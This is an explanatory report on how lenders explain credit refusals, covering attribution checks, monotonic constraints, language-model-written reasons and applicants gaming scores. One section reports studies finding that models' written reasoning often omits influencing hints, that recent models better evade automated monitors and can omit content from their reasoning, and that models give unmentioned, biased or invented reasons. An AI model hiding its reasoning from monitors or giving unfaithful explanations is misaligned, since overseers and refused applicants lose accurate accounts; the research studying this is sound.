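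*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* proposes shuffles that stay closer to the real data, and reports that they identify the important variables much better. But its method measures importance across a whole dataset, not the reasons for one person's decision. Conditional filling also avoids impossible applicants, but it again credits features the model doesn't use. As a compromise, the lender can keep independent filling, switch linked features together, and record how far each hybrid is from the nearest real applicant. If a reason depends mainly on hybrids unlike any applicant in the data, the lender should investigate before printing it.

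### Which way does the feature push?

A notice that says "too high" makes a claim about direction, and the lender can check it with a plot. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve takes one applicant, varies one feature and shows the model's score at each value. A partial dependence plot averages these curves over many applicants:

$$\mathrm{ICE}_i(v)=f(v,\,x_{i,-k}),\qquad \mathrm{PD}(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{ICE}_i(v)$$

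Here *v* is the trial value of feature *k*, and *x*<sub>i,−k</sub> is the rest of applicant *i*'s record. For the woman who barely uses her cards, the ICE curve for card use would be U-shaped. Her predicted risk would fall as her use rose to a moderate level, then increase, so "credit usage too high" is false. A lender can automate this check by moving the feature a little in the direction the notice implies and confirming that the predicted risk falls.

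The average plot is not enough for this purpose. In the formula behind Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the effect of card use depends on the age of the credit file. For people with no serious delinquency and a fixed credit limit, the log odds change by these amounts compared with zero card use:

| Card use | Established file | Very new file | Average, if 29% of files are very new |
|---|---|---|---|
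| 20% | +0.56 | −0.12 | +0.36 |
| 40% | +1.20 | −0.16 | +0.81 |
| 80% | +2.72 | 0.00 | +1.93 |

About 29% of the simulated files are less than four years old, so the last column roughly imitates a partial dependence plot. The values in that column rise all the way, and a lender looking only at that plot would mistakenly conclude that "too high" was a safe reason to give everyone. That reason would be wrong for someone with a very new file who uses 20% of her limit.

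ICE curves can also expose a faulty model. McBurnett and colleagues at Equifax drew one for an unconstrained neural network that scored applicants for subprime car loans, and found that the score improved as the amount past due increased. They attribute this to overlap between features. If other features already account for most of the penalty for late payment, the effect of the amount past due can have the wrong sign.

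These plots create impossible applicants too. If the lender sets the maxed-out applicant's card use to 5% but leaves the balances and limits alone, the figures contradict each other. FinRegLab recommends plotting the attributions of real observations against their feature values. Another option is an accumulated local effects plot, which changes the feature only slightly around the values that people have, averages the resulting changes in score, and adds them up along the range. This is generally more accurate when features are correlated, but it needs more data. It is also an average, so it can hide opposite effects in different groups, as a partial dependence plot can.

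### Splitting the reason or constraining the model

When very low and very high values are both risky, the lender can write two reasons, such as "too little recent card use" and "credit usage too high", and choose between them for each applicant. Most of the extra work is making sure each applicant gets the right reason.

The alternative is the constraint mentioned earlier, known as a monotonic constraint. For a feature that may only raise the predicted risk, it requires

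$$f(v',\,x_{-k})\ \ge\ f(v,\,x_{-k})\quad\text{whenever } v'>v$$

The constraint holds for every record, including impossible ones, so it rules out reversals of direction even where the model had no data. But it can make the model less accurate. Suppose 2,000 applicants with very low card use default at a rate of 8%, 4,000 with moderate use default at 4%, and those with high use default more often than either. A model whose predicted risk can only rise with card use cannot rank the low-use group as riskier than the moderate-use group. If card use is the only input, the best fit is to give both groups their combined rate of 320 defaults out of 6,000, or 5.3%. A lender with a 7% cut-off would then approve the low-use group, whose true risk is 8%, and a lender with a 5% cut-off would refuse the moderate-use group, whose true risk is 4%.

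If the lender adds a yes/no feature for very low card use, the model can recover the lost accuracy and each feature can keep a fixed direction. But the two features are linked by definition. If the lender changes them separately when it calculates attributions, it will create impossible applicants, such as one who barely uses their cards but is using 80% of their limit.

A constraint's effect on accuracy depends on whether the bend in the data is real. McBurnett and colleagues report that their unconstrained network fitted the development data better than the constrained one but predicted defaults less well in a later period, and that this has happened in every such comparison they have made. If the bends are mostly noise, removing them should help. But Equifax sells the constrained model, and this result doesn't show what happens when very low card use really is risky. The damage could also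 be hard to see in a single accuracy figure if few applicants have very low card use. Lenders should compare predicted and actual default rates at both ends of the range, using later applicants.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

A model's stated reasons could pass all these checks even though another, equally accurate model produces different ones. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) uses the term "Rashomon set" for a group of similarly good models, and "multiplicity" for differences in their behaviour that matter in context. Correlated features are one likely cause. If card use and card balances almost always move together, one model may put all its weight on card use and another all its weight on balances. A lender would refuse nearly the same people with either model, but the stated reasons would differ. Conditional Shapley values would split the credit about evenly between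 the two features in both models, which would make the reasons more stable but less faithful to either model.

If two models make the same decisions, that is only weak evidence that they have the same reasons. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) cites a finding by Brunet and colleagues that how much models' predictions differed did not reliably indicate how much their explanations differed.

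Lin and Wang's 100 models agreed closely on the most important features. The credit limit ranked first in 96 of the models, and Kendall's *W* for all 79 features was 0.9775. The middle of the ranking was much less stable. A feature for using revolving credit in August took 25 different places, from 15th to 61st. Such a feature is unlikely to be the top reason in many notices, but a feature that ranks in the middle overall can still be a principal reason for a particular person.

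Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated the effect of retraining a model from the effect of recalculating its attributions. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on a German dataset of 988 loans, but recalculation changed them more on Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 borrowers. Each calculation on that second dataset compared the borrower with a new random sample of 100 people. For one type of neural network, two calculations for the same model and borrower gave different leading features 42.9% of the time. Choosing more representative samples reduced this to 32.0%.

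Those percentages probably overstate the problem for adverse action notices. Hwang and colleagues ranked features by absolute size, so a leading feature could be one that helped the borrower, and they didn't group features into reasons. They also found that replacing the random samples with a summary of the training data made the results much more consistent, but not necessarily accurate. In 78% to 90% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those calculated with the full data by more than the study's benchmark for random variation.

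Other evidence is more reassuring. *CredWise* (2026) reports that a credit model's importance rankings were nearly identical in 2017 and 2018, with a correlation of 0.9959 and the same top five features, even though the distribution of card use had shifted noticeably since the training period. The comparison used different years of data and measured importance across a whole population, so it doesn't show whether rankings stay the same after retraining or whether the reasons for individual refusals are stable. Highly correlated rankings can also have different top features. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), which covers transport rather than credit, found correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 between rankings from models with similar accuracy. But the average overlap between their top-five lists (shared features divided by all features on either list)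 was only 0.44, which is about the score for two lists with three features in common.

Lin and Wang advise extra scrutiny before a lender uses a high-ranking but unstable feature in explanations to customers. A US lender can't leave such a feature off a notice when it is a principal reason for the decision, so the lender has to deal with the instability before launch, for example by merging near-duplicate features or by averaging the scores of several retrained models. If the models use the same reference group, the Shapley values of the averaged score are the averages of the separate models' values, so the reasons become steadier and still describe the model that made the decision.

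## Reasons written by language models

The explanations tested so far start as numbers, whereas a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes explanations directly as text. An organisation can use one in two ways. It can give the language model the whole application, let it approve or refuse, and ask it for its reasons. Or it can leave the decision to a conventional scoring model, compute the attributions, and have the language model turn them into sentences.

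When a language model only words the reasons for a decision, a checker can compare each sentence with the attribution table. No such table exists when the language model makes the decision itself. Its explanation is more output from the same program, and the main way to check it from outside is to see how the model decides other applications.

### When the model makes the decision

A counterfactual test does for text what the perturbation test does for a scoring model. Suppose a model refuses a loan application and cites the applicant's debts. The tester would then:

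1. Run the unedited application several times, to make sure that the refusal is stable.
2. Change one fact, such as the applicant's occupation, everywhere it appears in the file.
3. Run the model on the edited application.
4. If the decision changes, check whether the original explanation gave the occupation as a reason.
5. Repeat with other facts and other applicants.

| | Explanation cites the fact | Explanation does not cite it |
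|---|---|---|
| Decision changes | Consistent with a faithful explanation | The explanation left out a reason |
| Decision stays the same | The stated reason may have had no effect | Consistent with a faithful explanation |

As in perturbation tests, a cited fact may be a real reason even if changing it alone makes no difference. Text is also harder to edit cleanly than a table. A man's file may reveal his sex through his first name, his pronouns and a reference from an employer, and an edit that misses one of them tests very little.

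Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of test and ran it on seven models, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications, 1,336 job applications and 1,500 university applications. A language model read 30 sample applications for each task and proposed factors that might sway a decision. For each factor, the system then wrote two versions of an application, one that stressed the factor and one that removed it. The effect is the difference in approval rates:

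$$\Delta=\frac{n_+-n_-}{n}$$

Here *n*<sub>+</sub> is the number of applications the model approved only with the factor present, *n*<sub>−</sub> is the number approved only with the factor absent, and *n* is the total. The subtraction matters because the model answered each version only once, and some decisions would probably have flipped on a rerun anyway. The researchers reported a factor as an unmentioned influence if its effect was statistically significant and the model gave it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

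On the loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved people with a minority religious affiliation 3.7 percentage points more often, and it gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its stated reason for refusing one was the debt-to-income ratio, and its stated reason for approving the other was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed that same ratio. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points. One of Google's Gemma models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English by 4.8 points and those who wrote formally by 4.4.

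These effects are small, so for most applicants the unmentioned factor made no difference and the explanation was right to omit it. But nobody reading a single refusal could tell whether the factor had changed that decision, and US lenders are not allowed to use religion at all.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The method caught 85% of the secret preferences and never reported an open one as hidden. But it can find only factors that someone or something has proposed, and its edits may change more than intended, which is why a quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors.

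The study provides limited evidence about lending because the loan applications were synthetic, all seven models date from 2025, and no lender's own system was tested. Few public studies compare a language model's stated reasons with the measured influence of each factor on its credit or hiring decisions, so a lender that wants to use a current model for decisions would have to make that comparison itself.

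#### Supplying what was missing

Some reasons cite missing information, such as "no proof of income". The tester can supply the missing fact and see whether the decision changes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with quiz questions in which small models chose between films or people based on short profiles. If a model ruled out a film because its profile didn't give the director's date of death, Rastogi added a sentence with a date. As a control, Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

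With three models and four options per question, the missing fact moved the choice towards the edited option more than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57), but the comparison was inconclusive with other models and with six options. Irrelevant sentences also had more effect when added to an option criticised in the model's reasons than to one not mentioned there. A lender running such tests should therefore include irrelevant edits, or it may mistake the effect of any change for the effect of a particular fact.

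Rastogi also found that in about 32% of the specific complaints, the fact reported as missing was in the profile. An applicant refused for "no proof of income" would be justifiably angry to find that the payslips were in the file. This kind of error can be detected without a rerun.

#### Can a reader predict the next decision?

A faithful explanation should also help someone predict what the model would do with a slightly different case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from health and business data, with questions such as whether an employee would leave or whether someone earned more than $50,000. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features.

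The model decided the first case and explained itself. Five other language models then predicted its decision on the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, the measure is

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the net share of wrong predictions that the explanations correct. If the explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so NSG is 30%.

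Explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations by a different model that reached the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks. But 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. For the larger models, the rate was mostly 6% to 8%. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women and cited a principle of not intervening, but it swerved into the men when the researchers swapped the two groups.

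I don't think an average gain is enough for a refusal notice, because each applicant is owed accurate reasons. The predictors were also language models, and people might draw different conclusions from the same text.

Averages can hide which facts an explanation gets wrong. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each fact affects a model's answers with how often the explanations mention it. For one medical question, Claude's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs on arrival, although other facts had much more effect on its answers. GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the patient's mental state only 10% of the time, although it was among the facts that most affected its answers.

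### Reading the model's working

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a lender might hope to use this text as a record of how the model reached its decision. Researchers have tested whether the text is such a record mainly by planting hints in prompts. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with misleading cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step reasoning did not mention them.

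In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and measured how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer. According to Young, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions with and without each hint. In 10,276 cases the answer switched to the wrong option the hint suggested, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double its earlier figure, probably because the new hints were blunter and the judging was looser, though the model may also have changed. Judging the same responses a second way raised the overall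 rate to 82.6%. Comparing rates from different studies is therefore risky.

The kinds of hint that models acknowledged least often are common in loan files. The acknowledgement rate was 53.9% when the hint was an expert's opinion and 35.5% when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer. A branch manager's note or a record of a previous refusal could plausibly have a similar effect on a lending decision.

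The gap between the reasoning and the final answer was even larger. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. An applicant would normally see only the final answer, so a lender that tests only the reasoning has not tested what the applicant reads.

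*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions, without artificial planted hints. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, though not perfectly so.

Newer models' written reasoning may be less informative. The UK AI Security Institute's latest report on this, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2 December 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to an article about the report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous limit among the models tested was about 6 minutes. An ordinary loan application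 is probably easier than such a problem, so a current model could reach a decision without writing down what led to it.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The report gives no figures for how often this happens in normal use. It also found that recent models were better at avoiding automated monitors.

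OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Both are imperfect indicators, but together they also suggest that reading a model's reasoning will become less useful for oversight as models become more capable.

A lender should still investigate if the reasoning mentions an applicant's religion as a drawback. But if the reasoning doesn't mention religion, the lender has to edit the application and rerun the model to find out whether religion mattered.

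### When the model only words the reasons

To check the worded reasons, a second language model reads the letter without seeing the attribution table and lists each factor with its stated value, direction and rank. An ordinary program then compares this list with the table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that works this way and uses mismatches as feedback on the draft.

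For the applicant with the maxed-out cards, whose overdue card payments had the largest attribution, a letter could go wrong in several ways:

| Error | What it might look like in the letter |
|---|---|
| Omission | No mention of the overdue card payments |
| Wrong direction | "Your use of credit worked in your favour" |
| Wrong order | "We refused you mainly because of your bankruptcy" |
| Wrong value | "You are using 10% of your credit limit" |
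| Invented cause | "Your income is unstable" |

A sentence about a real factor can also contain an invented cause. "Your late payments show that you can't manage money" starts from a factor in the table but adds a claim that isn't in the scoring model's output. A program that compares only factors, values, directions and ranks won't catch the added claim, so people also need to read a sample of the letters.

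#### How often the wording is wrong

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions each, covering credit, employment and education. Each model received the applicant's data and the three features with the largest SHAP values, positive or negative. These are the shares of checked statements that were right, in per cent:

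| Model | Value | Direction | Order | Direction, credit cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 60.5 |

Omissions were rarer. The three larger models mentioned nearly all of the top three features, and the two small ones missed 3% to 6%. But even at 98% accuracy per statement, 100 letters with three factors each would contain about six wrong directions.

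In 86% of the direction errors, the letter attributed the refusal to something that had helped the applicant. In the credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour. That sounds like a weakness, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors plausible falsehoods.

A US lender can prevent most direction errors by giving the language model only the factors that counted against the applicant, since only those belong among the principal reasons. The direction figures in the table therefore probably overstate the problem for adverse action notices. Errors in order and invented causes are harder to prevent this way.

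The models were most likely to make things up when the supplied factors didn't seem to justify the decision. For a third of the students in the education data, all three leading factors pointed towards passing. Two of the models presented strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts to fit the decision, telling employees who had outside job offers that they had received few. Three models mentioned students' health in their explanations, despite a statement in the prompt that the scoring model hadn't used it.

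The errors also affected women more than men. In the employment data, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the model got the direction of the leading factor right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding the employees' sex from the model would not fix an error that comes from their work history. A lender should compare error rates between groups even if the language model never sees a protected characteristic.

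*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a credit case in which a language model's explanation was badly wrong. An applicant earning $92,000 a year wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the scoring model put the chance of default at 94%. The size of the loan had by far the largest attribution, but the explanation didn't mention it. Instead, it listed the applicant's age, income and venture plans as reasons for the high risk, when all of these had lowered the predicted risk. The prompt included an instruction to use the supplied factors, and the text was fluent enough to pass a quick read. This is a single case from a very small model, with 2.7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

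#### What a matching table can miss

The comparison depends on the program that extracts the claims. When Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand, 94 were completely correct. That accuracy is enough to estimate an error rate, but a lender that uses the check to approve individual letters would miss some errors and hold back some correct letters.

"Direction" in these studies also means only whether a factor raised or lowered the risk. The reason "Credit usage too high" would therefore pass for the woman who barely uses her cards, as it does in a perturbation test, unless the program also checks whether her usage is high.

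A letter can be correct in every sentence and still leave out something the applicant needs. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested 20 language models on refusals that follow from written rules, such as those for US public housing. One family had more than $100,000 in assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone was enough for a refusal. A small Gemma model mentioned only the assets. If the family had reduced its assets and applied again, it would still have been refused because of the home.

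When several rules applied, the strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in 92% to 99% of cases cited enough facts that changing them would make approval possible. The small open models did so in 23% to 70% of cases. With four or more independent reasons, the strongest models averaged 84%. Lenders that automatically refuse applicants for a bankruptcy or a low income use the same kind of rules, though the rules tested were not credit scores.

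The study also shows that a lender could choose the wrong check by having explanations judged on correctness. Three language models acting as judges rated 84–89% of the explanations highly for correctness, but those ratings barely separated sufficient explanations from insufficient ones. When Arunkumar V asked whether fixing the cited problems would lead to approval, the best judge rated a sufficient explanation above an insufficient one about 97% of the time. Giving the writing model a complete list of the reasons also helped, and three small open models then wrote sufficient explanations in 95% of cases on average.

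A lender probably doesn't need a language model to write an ordinary adverse action notice. Most lenders can have staff write one approved sentence for each possible reason and let a program choose among them, which rules out invented causes. A language model could add details, such as which account was overdue, but then the lender has to check each letter. US model risk guidance excludes generative AI, so lenders have no ready-made standard for how many errors are acceptable. Pratama and Tseng recommend sending a fixed template whenever a generated text fails a check.

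## How applicants can use stated reasons to game a score

Even when a notice is accurate and clear, the lender may not like what applicants do with it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as a game with two moves. The lender first publishes its rule for approving people. Each applicant then studies the rule and decides whether to change anything before the lender applies it. Changes take money or effort, so applicants make them only if approval is worth it.

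In symbols, let *x* be the applicant's current record and *V* what the loan is worth to them. Let *a*(*x*′) be 1 if the lender would approve the record *x*′ and 0 if it would not, and let *c*(*x*, *x*′) be the cost of changing *x* into *x*′. The applicant's best response is

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x'}\bigl[V\,a(x')-c(x,x')\bigr]$$

An applicant who already qualifies changes nothing. Anyone else looks for the passing record with the lowest cost to reach, and moves to it if that cost is below *V*. If the cost equals *V*, Hardt and colleagues assume that the applicant doesn't move.

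Applicants need only some idea of what raises a score to game it, and the reasons listed in an adverse action notice give them one. They can do this even though real lenders don't publish their whole rule and a notice reveals much less than the whole rule would.

### Gaming and improvement

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. Hardt and colleagues point out that parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. This would raise the prediction without helping the child learn. The school would have no reason to object if the parents instead changed something that did help the child learn.

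The difference lies in the true outcome, which in lending is repayment. Let *s* be a score where higher is better, and let *Y* = 1 mean that the applicant would repay. An applicant who changes *x* to *x*′ raises the score in both of these cases:

| | Score | Chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | *s*(*x*′) > *s*(*x*) | Unchanged |
| Improvement | *s*(*x*′) > *s*(*x*) | Higher |

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives an insurance example. A driver who adds safety features to a car lowers both the predicted and the true chance of a claim. If claims are also correlated with the car's colour, a driver can lower the prediction by picking a different colour, without changing the true chance of a claim.

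The same feature can allow both real improvement and gaming. Someone can halve the share of her credit limit that she uses by paying off half the balance or by getting the limit doubled. A model that uses only this ratio scores the two changes the same, although the first leaves her with less debt and the second probably takes one phone call. So a lender that sorts its features into safe and gameable ones also has to consider how people would change them.

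Lying also fits the same definition, though the law treats it separately. In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, a theoretical study of credit lending, Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025) give each applicant a true feature, such as real income, and an observed one, such as declared income. Faking takes little effort but raises only the observed feature, while improving raises both and takes much more effort. Parents who buy unread books have the same effect on the prediction as applicants who lie, even though the parents have not lied to anyone.

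One complication for lenders is timing. Kühne and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues on car insurers that monitor drivers for a limited period to set their premiums. The drivers changed their behaviour while they were being monitored, which made the insurers' predictions worse. A driver who brakes gently for those weeks is safer during them, but the insurer wants to know how they will drive for the rest of the year. An applicant who clears a card balance just before applying and then runs it up again is doing much the same thing.

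Gaming also sometimes corrects a mistake. A reliable payer may fail a score because her credit history is short. If she pads her file, her chance of repaying doesn't change, so this is gaming by definition, but that chance was already high and the lender gains a good customer. In Couto and colleagues' model, when a lender is strict, applicants who would have repaid anyway must also make an effort to look better. Gaming damages the lender when it is done by people who won't repay.

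It is hard to tell in advance whether a change would be gaming or improvement, because that depends on what causes repayment, and a model trained to predict repayment doesn't show that. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) mention an argument by Miller and colleagues that telling the two apart requires a complete account of how the features and the outcome cause one another. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez avoid the problem by assuming that people who change their record become as likely to repay as those who already had such a record, which amounts to assuming that nobody games.

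### An example with borrowed accounts

Suppose a lender calculates a score as

$$s = 2\times\text{payment index}+\text{number of old accounts}$$

and approves anyone with at least 10. An applicant has a payment index of 3 and two old accounts, so she scores 8. She can raise the index by one point through real effort, such as months of paying every bill on time, at a cost of 3. Or she can "borrow" an old account by paying a stranger to put her name on it. Each borrowed account costs 1 and does nothing for her ability to repay. The loan is worth 2.5 to her.

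| What she does | New score | Cost | Gain if the loan is worth 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the payment index by 1 | 10 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Borrow one account | 9 | 1 | −1 |
| Borrow two accounts | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |

Applicants benefit from gaming the score but not from becoming more likely to repay. Suppose people with a score of 8 repay 82% of the time and people with a 10 repay 90% of the time. If an applicant games her score from 8 to 10, the lender will think she has a 90% chance of repaying when her chance is still 82%.

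A more valuable loan wouldn't change her choice. If it were worth 3.5, she would gain 0.5 by raising her payment index but 1.5 by borrowing two accounts, because each extra point of score costs 1.5 through the index and 1 through borrowed accounts. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) proves more generally that if costs rise in proportion to the size of the change, a rational applicant changes only the feature with the lowest cost per point. She would choose honest effort only if borrowed accounts cost more than 1.5 each and the loan were worth more than 3.

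If applicants who only just passed have an average payment index of 3.25 and an average of 3.5 old accounts, she is 0.5 points short on payments and 1.5 short on accounts, so a one-line notice lists "too few established accounts". That reason is correct and comes from one of the approved methods, but she also learns the cheap way to pass from it. If she had known only that her payment history counted against her, she would have done nothing, because fixing it would have cost more than the loan was worth. The lender can't solve this by listing payment history instead, because US law doesn't let it leave out a principal reason.

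### How much each kind of explanation gives away

Notices differ in how much they help someone who wants to game the score.

| What the applicant learns | Example | What she still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| A ranked reason | "Number of established accounts" comes first | Whether she has too many or too few, and by how much |
| A reason with a direction | "Too few established accounts" | How many more she needs |
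| An exact target | "Four established accounts would have been enough" | Whether another route is cheaper |
| Targets given to many people | The targets of several refused applicants | Little, if the rule is simple |

The official US comments allow a ranked reason that doesn't say whether a factor was too high or too low, which can mislead both honest and dishonest applicants. Someone who reads "number of established accounts" might close two accounts when the problem was that she had too few.

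An applicant who is told only the direction knows that she needs more accounts but not how many. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she needs one, two, three or four more. If she borrows *k* of them and reapplies, she has a *k*/4 chance of a loan worth 2.5. Her expected benefit is 0.625*k* and her cost is *k*, so she loses on average whatever number she picks, and the vague notice is enough to deter her. The vagueness would protect the lender less if she could borrow one account at a time and reapply after each. She would then need 2.5 accounts on average and, if applications were free, would break even.

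With an exact target, the applicant doesn't have to guess. She borrows two accounts, gets the loan and comes out 0.5 ahead. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez study explanations that show a refused applicant a record the lender would certainly approve. In their model, she needs to know nothing else about the lender's policy to decide whether the benefit is worth the cost of reaching that record. The European Court of Justice suggested a similar explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case, so a European lender that follows the suggestion could tell gamers more than a US lender does with four short phrases. The same target is also the most useful thing an honest applicant could receive.

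Someone who collects enough targets can work out the approval rule. Suppose a credit-repair firm has two clients. The applicant above, with a payment index of 3, has learned that four accounts would be enough. The other client, with an index of 4 and one account, has learned that two would be enough. If the firm knows that the score is a weighted sum of these two features, it can infer that one point of payment index offsets two accounts. It then knows the whole approval line and can tell any future client the easiest way to pass. For a weighted sum of *d* features, *d* such targets are usually enough.

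Ranked reasons reveal a model more slowly. They show only that one shortfall was larger than another, and a firm selling advice doesn't know the averages that the lender used for comparison. Credit models with hundreds of features and many joint effects are also much harder to reconstruct than a sum of two features. Günther and colleagues proved that even many explanations may not be enough to determine a very flexible model. But the firm only needs suggestions that usually work, and it can learn which ones do by watching its clients reapply.

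Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez note that a single person could do the same by posing as many different applicants. Some insurers' websites already let customers enter their details and see whether they qualify for a deal. Keeping the explanations secret does not prevent this, because outsiders can often learn about a rule from its decisions alone, as Hardt and colleagues observe.

### Evidence of real gaming

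The borrowed accounts in the example have a counterpart in US credit scoring. A cardholder can add an authorised user, who may spend on the card but doesn't owe the debt. Credit bureaus commonly add the account to the user's file, and many parents use this to help their children start a credit history. Companies then began selling places on strangers' old cards, which had good payment records, to people who wanted a better score. The buyers usually never received the card. In 2007 Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, announced that its next version would ignore authorised-user accounts. It dropped the plan in 2008, partly because Regulation B requires lenders that consider credit history to consider accounts shared by spouses. It said the new version would still count authorised-user accounts but limit the effect of bought ones. The episode shows that people will pay to game a score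 and that the scorer took this seriously, but not how many buyers got the idea from a notice.

Mobile lenders in Kenya calculate scores from how applicants use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) quotes a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied one lender's approvals for several months with 30 SIM cards. Once he had worked out the rule, seemingly from the lender's decisions alone, he took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Ordinary customers respond to these scores too. In a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed wanting larger digital loans among their top five reasons for keeping savings in a mobile money account. This may well be improvement rather than gaming, since people with savings have something to repay with.

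#### The Kenyan experiment

Björkegren and colleagues also ran the most direct test of how people respond when they learn a rule. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid participants cash if their phone use looked like that of a certain kind of person. One weekly message offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that the participant was a high earner.

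They first measured how easily people could change each behaviour, by paying randomly chosen amounts for single actions, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. They assumed that the cost of a change rises with its square. In that case, a person whose natural level of behaviour *k* is *x*<sub>k</sub>, and who earns *β*<sub>k</sub> for each extra unit, will choose

$$x_k^{*}=x_k+\frac{\beta_k}{c_k}$$

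where *c*<sub>k</sub> measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The estimates were about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, in cents. A reward of one cent each would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. Receiving calls was harder to change than making them, and average call length was harder still. People also differed. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th, so a gameable rule favours people who are good at gaming.

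In the main test, one group learned only which trait the app was trying to guess. The other group also saw the formula. The study's online appendix, by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), gives an example: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts sent or received, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Participants in this group could also move sliders to see what they would earn. These are the results for a standard prediction rule, except that the first row covers all the rules tested:

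| | Knew only the trait | Saw the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated changes in behaviour that went the rewarded way | 38.5% | 75.4% |
| Typical payment error, all traits | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Typical payment error, income only | $3.55 | $3.68 |

The payment error is the gap between what a participant received and what someone with their true trait should have received. Across all traits, revealing the formula raised this error by 23%. The error rose much less under a rule built to anticipate manipulation.

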